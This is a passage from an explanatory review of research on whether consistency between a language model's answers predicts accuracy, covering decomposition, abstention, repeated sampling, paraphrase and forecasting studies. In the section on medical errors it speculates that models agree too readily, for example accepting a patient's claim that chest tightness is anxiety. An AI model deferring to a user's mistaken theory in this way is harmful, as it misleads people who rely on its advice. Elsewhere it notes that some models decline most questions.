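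Another weakness, which is harder to remove, is that both quantities depend on the Direct answers, which determine the accuracy and are also one side of every comparison. Anything that makes those answers worse on a given dataset, such as a question style that a small model handles badly in one step, lowers both quantities. The Incremental and Assistive results also use the same Direct answers to the same questions, so the Incremental result is not an independent replication of the Assistive one.

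The correlation is weaker when the agreement rate is paired with the accuracy of the decomposed answer. Over all 54 points it falls to 0.93 for Assistive and 0.92 for Incremental, and among the three smallest models to 0.84 and 0.83. This is partly because decomposition often made these models more accurate without raising the agreement rate much. The same thing happened with Qwen2.5 72B on Bamboogle, where Assistive raised accuracy from 31.7% to 58.5% but the Direct and Assistive answers matched on only 40.6% of questions.

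A stricter test correlates agreement between the Direct and Assistive answers with the accuracy of the Incremental answers, so the two measures have no answers in common. The correlation is 0.90 over all 54 points and 0.74 for the three smallest models, though the second figure is rough because it comes from 18 points and only three models. The two measures are still not fully independent, since Assistive and Incremental follow the same plan. But the results suggest that the link across models is strong and that the near-perfect fit is partly due to the shared answers.

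### What decomposition does to accuracy

Decomposition usually improved the six open models' accuracy. Averaged over models and datasets, Assistive raised it by 10.9 percentage points and Incremental by 9.9. The gains varied widely between datasets. On Bamboogle, every open model gained at least 18 points from Assistive, and Qwen2.5 72B gained 27. On HotpotQA, none gained more than 5 points, and Qwen3 32B's accuracy fell slightly.

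The commercial models gained almost nothing. Assistive lowered their accuracy by 0.7 points on average, and many of the individual changes are too small to mean much. GPT-5.1's gain of 3.2 points on Bamboogle, for example, amounts to four questions. Incremental lowered accuracy in 16 of the 18 combinations of commercial model and dataset, and the average loss over all 18 was 3.4 points. The largest loss was GPT-5.1's on MuSiQue, from 53.9% to 46.1%.

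Madhwal and colleagues attribute the gains to scaffolding, in which the model has the facts but can't organize them unaided. In one of their examples, the question is how many more career home runs the player with the highest slugging percentage in 1954 hit than the first African American in Major League Baseball. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 142 directly. Given the plan, it named Willie Mays with 660 and Jackie Robinson with 141, and subtracted to get 519, the reference answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, however, and its losses roughly balanced such gains.

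They attribute the losses to shortcuts, where a correct Direct answer may come from an association that bypasses the intermediate facts. Asked when the cover artist of *The Savage Frontier* was born, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly gave 5 August 1948, the birth date of Larry Elmore. When it worked in steps, it named the wrong artist, Keith Parkinson, and gave a different date. A model is unlikely to guess an exact date, so it must have linked the book to Elmore in some form, even though it named someone else when asked for the artist. The disagreement revealed patchy knowledge even though the Direct answer was right.

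The way Incremental works may also explain its losses. Without the original question, the model has less context for resolving ambiguous names, and a mistake in the first step carries into all the later ones. Under Assistive, the model can at least tell what the steps are leading to.

Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the gains disappear in the strongest models because of a ceiling effect, in which these models already carry out the necessary steps internally. Their scores could still improve, since GPT-5.1 missed 46% of MuSiQue questions. If this explanation is right, the remaining errors come mostly from missing knowledge, which a plan cannot supply. Madhwal and colleagues write that decomposition "does not consistently fix underlying knowledge gaps", especially in stronger models.

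An earlier result on a different task is consistent with this. Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023) found in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* that decompositions stopped helping, and could hurt performance, once models had a few hundred or more training examples. They concluded that models can learn to decompose questions implicitly, even from limited data.

But the interfaces differ in more than the plan. Direct gives the model no worked examples and tells it to return only a final answer, while Assistive adds examples and has the model write out every intermediate answer. A small model might gain from the examples, or from being able to write more before answering, even without the plan. GPT-5.1 had a reasoning budget under every interface, so it could work through the steps before giving its Direct answer. The contrast between small and large models may therefore partly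 reflect whether a model could reason before answering. This could also explain some of the strong models' high agreement, since a model that reasons before giving a Direct answer may follow much the same steps as the plan. A Direct prompt that let the small models reason freely would help separate these explanations.

It is unclear whether this pattern extends to the stronger models that OpenAI and Google have since released, or to other kinds of work. According to Princeton's *Key Findings* on AI agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions), accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of new models, while overall reliability improved only a little. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it consistently. But Princeton's measure of reliability covers more than agreement between answers, and a long task offers many more chances to diverge than a three-step factual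 question.

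## Direct and decomposed answering: what agreement says about a single answer

The correlations across models don't show how likely a single answer is to be right when the decomposed answer matches the direct one. Madhwal and colleagues study this with a ratio they call the Reliability Multiplier and a rule for when a model should say "I don't know".

### The Reliability Multiplier

The multiplier covers only the questions that a model gets right under Direct. It divides the number on which the decomposed answer agrees by the number on which it doesn't:

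$$m = \frac{\text{right and agreed}}{\text{right and not agreed}}$$

With a multiplier of 4, the decomposed answers confirm four right Direct answers for each one that they contradict.

The published values range from 0.5 to 50.2. Mistral 7B scores 0.5 on CRAG and FRAMES with the Incremental interface, which means its step-by-step answers disagreed with two of its right answers for each one they matched. Most values for the three smallest models are below 4. Values for the open models with 32 to 72 billion parameters range from 1 to 12, and those for the commercial models range from 2.6 to 50.2, which Gemini 2.5 Pro reached on Mintaka with the Assistive interface.

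Madhwal and colleagues conclude that agreement becomes a stronger indicator of accuracy as models grow. The multiplier can't establish this because it leaves out the wrong answers. A model that answered every question the same way under both interfaces would have an infinite multiplier, but its agreement would carry no information about which answers were right. Gemini 2.5 Pro comes fairly close to that on Mintaka. Its Assistive answers matched about 250 of its right Direct answers and differed from about five, but they also matched about 28 of its wrong ones. An agreed answer was therefore right about 90% of the time, compared with 86% for all its Direct answers.

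A better test compares the multiplier with the agreement rate, $g$. Agreement raises the chance of being right if right answers are agreed more often than answers in general. The share of right answers that are agreed is $m/(1+m)$, so the condition is

$$\frac{m}{1+m} > g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m > \frac{g}{1-g}.$$

Mistral 7B's Direct and Incremental answers on FRAMES agreed only 13% of the time, so any multiplier above 0.15 meets the condition, and 0.5 does so easily. Gemini 2.5 Pro needs a multiplier of about 14 on Mintaka. The published figures meet the condition in all 108 combinations of model, dataset and decomposed interface. A multiplier below 1 means that the model contradicts most of its right answers, which is unsurprising if it contradicts most of its answers overall, so it doesn't mean that agreement is misleading. Madhwal and colleagues warn that the ratio is fragile where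 right answers are scarce, and Mistral 7B had only about 35 on FRAMES.

### How often an agreed answer is right

The multiplier covers only the questions that Direct answered correctly, but combining it with the accuracy and the agreement rate also gives the counts for wrong answers. Llama 3.3 70B answered 56 of Bamboogle's 123 questions correctly under Direct (45.5%). A multiplier of 10.2 means that Assistive gave the same answer on 51 of those 56 and a different one on 5. The two methods agreed on 59 questions in total (48.0%), so 8 of the agreed answers were wrong. They disagreed on the other 64, and Direct was wrong on 59 of these.

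The table below shows the same calculation for two more cases. Madhwal and colleagues don't publish these counts, which are calculated from rounded figures and could be off by a question or two.

| Model and dataset | Agreed, right | Agreed, wrong | Not agreed, right | Not agreed, wrong | Agreed answers that are right | Other answers that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Bamboogle | 51 | 8 | 5 | 59 | 86% | 8% |
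| GPT-5.1, CRAG | 98 | 35 | 8 | 22 | 74% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B, MuSiQue | 12 | 24 | 21 | 225 | 33% | 9% |

GPT-5.1 has the highest multiplier of the three, at 12.4, but its agreement is less informative than Llama's. On CRAG, its agreed answers were right 74% of the time, compared with 65% for all its Direct answers. It also repeated 35 of its 57 errors (61%) under Assistive, even though Madhwal and colleagues justify their method by saying that knowledge is typically stable while made-up answers vary at random.

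Qwen3 8B has a multiplier of only 0.6 on MuSiQue, yet its answers were about four times as likely to be right when direct and decomposed answering agreed as when they disagreed. The answers they agreed on were still wrong two times in three, so a user would be unwise to trust them.

The paper also reports the share of errors that disagreement catches, which provides a check on these counts. For Llama on Bamboogle, the table implies 88% and the paper reports 90%. The two figures are 39% and 40% for GPT-5.1 on CRAG, and 90% and 91% for Qwen3 8B on MuSiQue.

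In some other cases, the reported figures don't match. GPT-5.1's Direct and Assistive answers to Bamboogle disagreed on 14 questions, and its multiplier of 20.2 implies that the Direct answer was wrong on nine of them. The reported precision and recall imply 12, which would put the multiplier at 51. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Mintaka, the multiplier implies that three quarters of the contradicted answers were wrong, but the reported precision is 52%. The figures may come from different runs or different passes of the automatic judge. Either way, a multiplier based on only a few contradicted answers is imprecise.

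Pooling the six datasets gives larger counts and steadier results. These figures are also calculated from the published percentages, with Assistive as the second interface.

| Model | Direct accuracy on all questions | Questions where the answers agree | Direct accuracy on those questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 80% | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 41% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17% | 21% | 51% |

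Agreement between direct and decomposed answers improves the odds of a correct answer most for the two weaker models, but keeping only the answers that agree discards most of their answers. The same filter keeps four fifths of GPT-5.1's answers, and about one in six of those is still wrong.

### Abstaining when the answers differ

Madhwal and colleagues use this signal in a rule called Disagreement-Based Abstention. The model answers a question under Direct and again under Assistive or Incremental. If the judge finds that the two answers differ in meaning, the system returns "I don't know". The rule needs no training and no access to the model's probabilities.

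The paper compares it with two simpler methods. One asks the model "Are you sure?" about its Direct answer and withholds the answer if the model says no. The other lets the model answer "I don't know" from the start, after showing it 15 worked examples, four of which end with that answer.

The scores are AUROC and F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With a yes-or-no signal, AUROC is the average of the share of wrong answers that the rule withholds and the share of right answers that it keeps. Each cell below gives F1 and then AUROC. Assistive is the second interface.

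| Dataset | GPT-5.1, "Are you sure?" | GPT-5.1, disagreement | Llama 3.3 70B, "Are you sure?" | Llama 3.3 70B, disagreement | Qwen3 8B, "Are you sure?" | Qwen3 8B, disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bamboogle | 0.47 / 0.66 | 0.73 / 0.81 | 0.51 / 0.63 | 0.92 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.93 / 0.82 |
| CRAG | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.53 / 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
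| FRAMES | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.89 / 0.78 | 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.93 / 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 0.51 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.53 / 0.62 | 0.84 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.87 / 0.76 |
| Mintaka | 0.42 / 0.66 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.49 / 0.64 | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.87 / 0.79 |
| MuSiQue | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.86 / 0.74 | 0.79 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.65 |

Disagreement has the higher F1 in 17 of the 18 pairs. (The paper's text gives 16, but its table shows 17.) Most of the advantage comes from recall. Llama 3.3 70B tends to confirm its answers when asked whether it is sure, so that question identified only 37% of its errors on Bamboogle, while disagreement identified 90%.

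F1 is a poor measure for weak models, however. A rule that withholds every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the error rate, $e$, so its F1 is $2e/(1+e)$. For Qwen3 8B on MuSiQue that is 0.94, higher than the 0.91 from disagreement, and on the other five datasets the two scores are within about 0.01 of each other. Qwen's high F1 scores are therefore little evidence that disagreement detects its errors. AUROC is more useful here because withholding every answer scores 0.5. By that measure disagreement still predicts Qwen's errors, but much better on Bamboogle (0.82) than on MuSiQue (0.65).

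Disagreement did worse than "Are you sure?" only for GPT-5.1 on CRAG, where its F1 of 0.53 was barely above the 0.52 from withholding every answer. "Are you sure?" caught some of the errors that both interfaces repeated, and withholding an answer when either method flagged it raised F1 to 0.75 and AUROC to 0.81. Combining the methods also helped GPT-5.1 on HotpotQA, but only by a few points. For the two open models, the combination usually lowered AUROC because it withheld too many correct answers. On CRAG, Qwen3 8B's AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

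### Is a second interface better than more samples?

Disagreement between interfaces might just reflect the randomness that repeated samples would reveal more simply. To find out, Madhwal and colleagues drew seven answers per question under Direct, one with greedy decoding and six at a temperature of 0.7, and withheld the answer unless at least four of the seven had the same meaning. (GPT-5.1 gave seven answers on its default settings.)

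This rule caught very few errors. On MuSiQue, it caught 5% of GPT-5.1's errors, while disagreement with Assistive caught 59%. For Llama 3.3 70B, it caught between 2% and 7% of errors on the four datasets tested. The answers it withheld were usually wrong: its precision for GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue was 86%, compared with 75% for disagreement.

That comparison is lopsided, though. The sampling rule accepts an answer that three of seven samples contradict, whereas the disagreement rule accepts nothing that its one check contradicts. Madhwal and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis on Bamboogle, FRAMES and MuSiQue, in which they varied the number of matching samples required and kept the threshold with the best F1. It was always six or seven out of seven. The averages over the three datasets were:

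| Model | Seven samples, F1 / AUROC | Disagreement with Assistive, F1 / AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.83 / 0.72 | 0.92 / 0.74 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.92 / 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.61 / 0.73 |

With the tuned threshold, repeated sampling nearly closes the AUROC gap for the two Qwen models and scores higher for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its F1 is somewhat inflated because the threshold was chosen on the same questions used to compute it. AUROC avoids that problem, although a count from one to seven can rank answers more finely than a yes or no.

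Llama 3.3 70B is the exception. Even the tuned rule missed 45% of its errors, and in those cases at least six of its seven samples agreed on the wrong answer. Disagreement between its Direct and Assistive answers caught 88% of the errors. Direct requires short answers, which probably leave little for sampling noise to change. Llama's Assistive answers were also much more accurate on these datasets, so some of the advantage may come from checking a poor answer against a better one rather than from the change of route.

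In an independent comparison, agreement with an answer to an altered prompt also predicted correctness better than agreement with a resample, though by a smaller margin. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested eight open models on 6,000 questions in mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge and short factual answers. Each model gave a greedy answer, then a second answer as a check. The second answer was either a resample at a temperature of 0.8 or a greedy answer to an altered prompt, which listed the options in reverse order, asked for the equations first, or asked the model to name the fact it was relying on. The AUROC was 0.787 with the altered prompt and 0.754 with the resample, and the two checks used nearly the same amount of computation.

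Chejarla also tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely a set of samples is spread over different meanings. It scored 0.808 with three samples and 0.829 with ten. All of these scores use the model's stated confidence to break ties. Without it, the altered prompt scores 0.728, the resample 0.679 and three-sample entropy 0.733. So one altered prompt predicted correctness better than one resample and about as well as three samples. Ten samples did better than either but took five times as much compute as the altered prompt.

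A check by a model from another family did better still, scoring 0.819 with only two calls. When the greedy answer, the answer to the altered prompt and the other model's answer all had to agree, 70% of answers remained, and these still included 16% of the errors. None of Chejarla's altered prompts gives the model a plan of sub-questions, so the results support the general idea of changing how a model reaches its answer but don't test decomposition.

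### Cost and the need for a plan

In Madhwal and colleagues' tests, a single Direct answer used about 830 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Asking "Are you sure?" raised the total to 1,054. Checking for disagreement with Assistive used 4,702 tokens over four calls, which presumably include one to produce the plan and one for the judge. Incremental averaged 4,912 tokens over 6.4 calls, and seven samples with a judge used 5,420 over eight. Checking against Assistive therefore used about 13% fewer tokens than repeated sampling, but both methods used more than five times as many as a single answer.

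Unlike the disagreement rule, repeated sampling needs no plan. The disagreement results relied on hand-checked plans, which a user with a new question won't have. Madhwal and colleagues had Qwen2.5 72B write plans, and a manual audit found 103 of 120 (86%) valid. They expect weaker models to plan less reliably. A bad plan can lead a model to a different answer even if it has all the facts, so automatic plans would probably make the rule withhold more correct answers.

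### What the disagreements contain

The rule sometimes withholds a right answer, as it would with the Wilshire Grand Center in the Yosemite example. It works as intended in another case, where GPT-5.1 was asked for the year work began on the world's second longest road tunnel. When asked directly, it answered 2002. When given the plan, it named the Yamate Tunnel and answered 1992, which matches the reference.

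Madhwal and colleagues sorted the cases they call inconsistent for GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by which answer was right. For both models, both answers were wrong in about 67% of these cases, which the researchers interpret as gaps in knowledge. Only the Assistive answer was right in 15% of GPT-5.1's cases and 17% of Gemini's, and only the Direct answer was right in 18% and 17%, respectively.

However, the 67% seems to be a share of all questions with an error, including those where both interfaces gave the same wrong answer. It can't be a share of disagreements alone, because GPT-5.1's answers disagreed on 30 CRAG questions, and no set of 30 cases can produce the CRAG breakdown of 9.7%, 11.3% and 79.0%. The smallest set that can is 62, which is close to the 65 questions on which at least one of the two answers was wrong. On the other datasets, the percentages don't fit the number of disagreements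 for either model. The paper's discussion also describes the 67% as a share of "failures".

The published rates imply that when the two answers disagreed, both were wrong roughly 40 to 50% of the time. GPT-5.1's two answers disagreed on about 280 of the 1,433 questions. Only the Direct answer was right on roughly 80 of these, only the Assistive answer on another 80, and neither on about 120. A user who sees such a disagreement has no good reason to prefer either answer, so withholding both is sensible.

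In some cases where both replies were marked incorrect, the model did not really give a wrong answer. When asked for the father of the father of Anwer Ali, Gemini 2.5 Pro replied "the grandfather of Anwer Ali" under Direct and "Unknown" under Assistive. The judge marked both as incorrect, although "Unknown" is what an abstention rule is meant to produce.

For weaker models, abstaining can discard a correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B was right on 89 Bamboogle questions with Assistive. Its Direct answers agreed on 51 of these, so the Assistive answer must have been right on about 38 of the 64 questions where the two differed, while the Direct answer was right on only five. The abstention scores don't reflect this loss because they are based only on the Direct answer. A user of that model would do better to take the decomposed answer than to accept "I don't know".

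## Are more consistent models more accurate? Positive, weak and reversed results

Madhwal and colleagues compared models' direct and decomposed answers and found a correlation of up to 0.98 between consistency and accuracy across models. Researchers who varied something else, such as the wording of the question or the order of the options, have found results ranging from an equally strong link to a negative one.

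### Changing the wording, the options or the random seed

*SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) tested nine open models with 7 to 405 billion parameters on two multiple-choice datasets, AGIEval (up to five options) and MMLU-Pro (up to ten), and on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. On the multiple-choice questions, it tried ten prompts, moved the right option to each position in turn, and sampled five times at a temperature of 0.7 with different random seeds, which determine the chance choices in sampling. Its consistency rate is the share of all pairs of answers to the same question that match.

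They describe the link between consistency and accuracy as positive but give no coefficient. Their published figures, with all the variations combined, imply Pearson correlations of 0.95 on AGIEval, 0.97 on MMLU-Pro and 0.98 on MATH. The correlations differ much more when each kind of variation stands alone:

| What varied | AGIEval | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Order of the options | 0.92 | 0.93 |
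| Random seed | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Random seed, without Qwen-2 7B | 0.95 | 0.91 |

A single model, Qwen-2 7B, causes most of the drop for random seeds. It was right on only 45% of MMLU-Pro questions, but 92.5% of its answer pairs matched across seeds, the highest rate of the nine models. Nearly half of its pairs must therefore have been the same wrong answer twice. The match rate fell to 66% when the order of the options changed and to 49% when the prompt changed. The model likely put almost all of its probability on one answer, so sampling noise rarely changed the result, even though it didn't understand the questions well. With only nine models, one outlier can strongly affect the correlation.

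*Same Question, Different Answers* tests 13 models on open-ended questions instead of multiple choice. Its main measure, the mismatch rate, is the share of questions on which the grade for the original wording differs from the most common grade across all the wordings. The paper doesn't report a correlation between consistency and accuracy, but if consistency is 100% minus the mismatch rate, its tables imply correlations of 0.96 on GSM8K and 0.95 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The correlation is 0.75 on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and about −0.1 on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions.

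Six of the models belong to the Qwen3 family, so they differ in size but share much of their design. These are their results in percent, with the thinking mode off:

| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K mismatch | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA mismatch | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA mismatch | SimpleQA declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 62.7 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 0.0 | 9.1 | 90.3 |
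| 1.7 billion | 83.1 | 11.4 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 1.1 | 21.8 | 62.4 |
| 4 billion | 90.8 | 5.7 | 35.7 | 19.0 | 1.7 | 20.3 | 48.5 |
| 8 billion | 93.2 | 4.8 | 47.4 | 15.7 | 3.0 | 16.3 | 49.0 |
| 14 billion | 94.6 | 3.3 | 62.6 | 11.7 | 5.0 | 16.3 | 24.8 |
| 32 billion | 94.2 | 4.1 | 65.2 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 15.0 | 28.0 |

On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the larger models are generally more accurate and more consistent, although the gains stop at 14 billion parameters for GSM8K. Turning on thinking mode improved both measures on average over the four datasets. On SimpleQA, the smallest model has the lowest mismatch rate because it declined to answer nine in ten questions, and a model that always replies "I don't know" is perfectly consistent. Qwen2.5 7B, from an earlier generation, declined 97% of the questions and had a mismatch rate of only 1.8%.

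The mismatch rate also compares grades rather than answers, so a model that gives five different wrong numbers to five wordings of a question counts as consistent. Llama 3 8B was right on only 30% of MATH-500 questions, yet its mismatch rate was 12%, about half that of Qwen3 0.6B, which was right on 59%. For mathematics, the paper therefore also reports how often the numbers match. On GSM8K, the average share of wordings that produce the most common number correlates with accuracy at above 0.99 across the 13 models. But all but one of them exceed 77% accuracy, and a model that accurate can't be very inconsistent.

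### Weak models that may always pick the same option

The clearest reversal is in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, which tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. Each model answered every question in its original wording and in five paraphrases by GPT-4o mini. Consistency here is the share of questions on which a model picks the same option for all six wordings. Across model-benchmark pairs, the correlation between consistency and accuracy is 0.79 for models with 16 billion parameters or more and −0.51 for those with up to 15 billion.

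The paper's explanation is that small models understand the questions poorly and may repeat an answer, often a wrong one, whatever the wording. Larger models can recognize a reworded question and keep their right answers. The paper concedes that this does not explain why the most "stubborn" small models are also most often wrong.

Its accuracy figures suggest a simpler reason, which is that some of the small models may have chosen the same option, such as the first, for every question. That would make them perfectly consistent and right about a quarter of the time. Six of them, from at least four developers, score within one percentage point of each other on every benchmark, with about 22% on ARC-C, 25% on HellaSwag and 23% on MMLU. Unrelated models are unlikely to match so closely by chance. At least three of the six had no training in following instructions, so they may not have responded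 to the request for an option number at all.

These models supply roughly a quarter of the points in the small group, probably all at the top left of the plot, and could account for much of the negative correlation. If so, the correlation of −0.51 reflects some small models failing to take the test more than it reflects small models holding on to mistaken beliefs. The positive correlation for large models pools different models and benchmarks, so differences in difficulty help to raise it, as they did in Madhwal and colleagues' data.

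### Models that agree with their own output

Mancoridis and Hitzig found a reversed result that can't be explained by models failing to take the test, because their ten models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They measured whether a model's later judgement agrees with what it produced, using 12 tests on 491 concepts in total. Two tests alter a multiple-choice question, four concern explanations, and six ask for examples or properties of a concept. In one of these six, the model names an example, lists its attributes, and then has to confirm that the example has them all. A Gemini 2.5 model gave the six-yard line in a soccer stadium as an example, listed attributes such as being clearly marked, and then rejected its own example.

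After correction for chance, the models averaged 0.89 at confirming their own valid example of a concept. They averaged −0.08, slightly worse than guessing, at writing deliberately incomplete reasoning for a correct answer and then recognizing it as incomplete.

Mancoridis and Hitzig related consistency to mistakes using 215 errors that physicians had confirmed in medical conversations with AI systems. In one conversation, a patient with heart disease reports chest tightness and asks whether it is really anxiety. The model replied that the symptoms fitted anxiety and only then mentioned emergency care, which should have come first. The researchers grouped the errors under 49 concepts, such as triage and epilepsy, and counted how many errors under each concept each model reproduced.

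They then predicted that share from the model's consistency on the concept and its accuracy on related questions from MedQA, a medical exam benchmark. The coefficient for consistency was 1.12 in log-odds. If a model reproduced 40% of the mistakes at a consistency of 0.5, the regression would predict that it reproduced 48% at 0.8. Models with better MedQA scores reproduced fewer mistakes, and the link with consistency remained after the researchers controlled for those scores. MedQA is a weak control, though, because the models averaged 90% on it and it doesn't test whether they put urgent advice first.

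The regression has 440 data points but very few models. According to the appendix, Gemini 3 Pro Preview dropped out of the medical analysis when Google discontinued access to it, which would leave nine models. Allowing for correlation between results from the same model raises the standard error from 0.22 to 0.53 and gives a p-value of 0.036. Without the incomplete-reasoning test, the coefficient falls to 0.62 with a p-value of 0.24. The evidence that consistent models make more mistakes therefore depends heavily on one unusual test.

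The choice of mistakes also limits the result. A language model extracted them from low-scoring conversations, and Mancoridis and Hitzig selected the 49 concepts by hand from the 150 most common tags. They measured how often a model repeats these mistakes, so a model that avoids them all could still make many others.

A tendency to say yes could also explain the correlation. In at least five of the six tests about examples and properties, and in the incomplete-reasoning test, "yes" is the consistent answer. A model that agrees too readily would score as consistent, and it might also accept a patient's theory that their chest tightness is anxiety. This is speculative, but such a tendency would produce the correlation even if consistency did not cause mistakes. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate consistency from a tendency to agree.

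The coefficient within a single model is much smaller, at 0.15. Its 95% confidence interval, about −0.5 to 0.8, excludes an effect as large as the one between models but not a moderate one. There is also little data for each concept, and in about a third of the model-concept combinations the outcome depends on the equivalent of one mistake or less.

### Forecasts and critiques

Consistency would be most useful where nobody has the answers yet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it can predict forecasting skill before the events happen, in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. A forecaster that gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning a presidential election must be wrong about at least one of them. The researchers applied ten logical rules like the one this breaks to forecasters built on eight language models, with and without chain-of-thought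 prompting. One measure of inconsistency was the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts.

The team measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. The team excluded forecasters that scored worse than 0.25, because including them would have made the correlation look stronger. Over all ten rules, the betting measure correlated with the Brier score at 0.62 on questions from prediction websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles. For a second, statistical measure, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.66. These positive correlations mean that the more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

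The results varied widely between rules. Under one rule, the probability of two events together must equal the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Violations of this rule, as scored by the betting measure, correlated with the Brier score at 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to one, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36.

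Part of the reason may be that a forecaster can satisfy some rules without any skill. A forecaster that says 50% to everything passes the rule about opposites, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but fails the rule about joint events, since 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. It passes seven of the ten rules. On the news questions, the three it fails had correlations of 0.63 to 0.75 by the betting measure, while only one of the other seven exceeded 0.21. The difference between the two groups is less clear on the website questions.

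Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them more consistent. Their program asked the model logically related questions and adjusted its forecasts to remove contradictions. The adjusted forecasts violated the targeted consistency rules less often, but they weren't reliably more accurate or more consistent with the other rules.

Philosophical arguments are even less likely to have an answer key. A post on the forum LessWrong, from researcher Caspar Oesterheld's blog, reports an experiment in which 32 models rated critiques on conceptual topics. The experiment measured accuracy with a ranking error, based on how often a model put pairs of critiques in the wrong order. To measure consistency, Oesterheld compared a model's average ratings of the same critique in two wordings, using 398 hand-checked rewrites and 20 to 40 samples of each wording. A model could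 look consistent by giving everything nearly the same rating, so the measure divides the difference between the two averages by how much the model's ratings vary overall.

Excluding one model that was about ten times as inconsistent as the next, ranking error and inconsistency had a Pearson correlation of 0.38, so the better models were somewhat more consistent. Including that model lowers the Pearson correlation to 0.19 but barely changes the Spearman correlation, from 0.36 to 0.35. GPT-4.1 Nano was among the most consistent models despite being small and cheap.

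Oesterheld then kept the model fixed and varied the instructions, the worked examples and the temperature. Over 116 combinations for GPT-5 Nano, the correlation was 0.24, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. Over 105 combinations for Claude Haiku 3, it was 0.03. Measurement error could be masking a stronger link, because the confidence intervals for nearly all the GPT-5 Nano combinations overlapped.

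### Why the results differ

Many of the weak and negative results come from tests where a model could score as consistent without any knowledge, by giving one fixed response such as always picking the first option, declining, forecasting 50% or saying yes. On open-ended mathematics problems, declining is the only such shortcut, because a model that gives the same number for every rewording of a problem has usually understood it in some way. This may be why the link is so strong on GSM8K. Seed consistency has a different weakness, since it rises whenever a model concentrates its probability on one answer, right or wrong.

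The correlation also depends on how widely the models vary in ability. The nine models in SCORE range from 41% to 73% accuracy on MMLU-Pro with all the variations combined, which makes a high correlation easy to get. Four of them, with 70 to 123 billion parameters, have consistency rates between 73.5% and 74.7% but accuracies from 59% to 67%, so consistency would be almost no help in choosing among them. A narrow range can't explain every weak result, however. Oesterheld tested nearly all the models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found a correlation of only 0.38.

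General ability probably accounts for much of the positive link, because stronger models tend to do better on almost any measure. A commenter on Oesterheld's post, whose team also studies consistency under rewording, expects this to confound many of the results. Paleka and colleagues checked by correlating the forecasters' Brier scores with their error rates on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlations were 0.55 on the website questions and 0.38 on the news questions, a little below the 0.62 and 0.49 for the betting measure of consistency. Consistency may therefore reflect some aspects of forecasting ability that MMLU doesn't measure, but the differences are small and the MMLU scores were only approximate matches for the forecasters.

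Studying one model at a time controls for general ability better. When the medical study did this, the link became too weak to detect. In Oesterheld's experiment, the link was weak for one model and absent for another, and making GPT-4o mini's forecasts more consistent didn't reliably improve them. So a correlation across models is poor evidence that making a given model more consistent will make it more accurate. But these experiments compared concepts, prompts and adjusted forecasts. They didn't test whether an answer is more likely to be right when there is more agreement on that particular question. In Madhwal and colleagues' data it was, even for the weakest models.

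## Repeated sampling: how well one model's agreement with itself predicts a right answer

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used 265,000 samples to test whether a model's agreement with itself on a question predicts a right answer. Agreement did predict correctness, but often only weakly, and it was the weakest predictor for the most consistent model.

### Ding's audit of GPT-4.1

For an assignment in a graduate computer science course, 53 students drew samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, taking 50 per question at a temperature of 1. Each student made one of three comparisons: GPT-4.1 nano against the larger GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers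 from 0 to 999. On average, 2.5 students sampled each question under each condition. The students wrote their own prompts, which adds noise but also helps show whether a result holds when the wording changes.

Ding calculated the Spearman correlation between a model's self-consistency on a question and whether its majority answer was right. GPT-4.1 mini has four rows below because it was included in all three comparisons, and in one of them it was run both with and without chain of thought.

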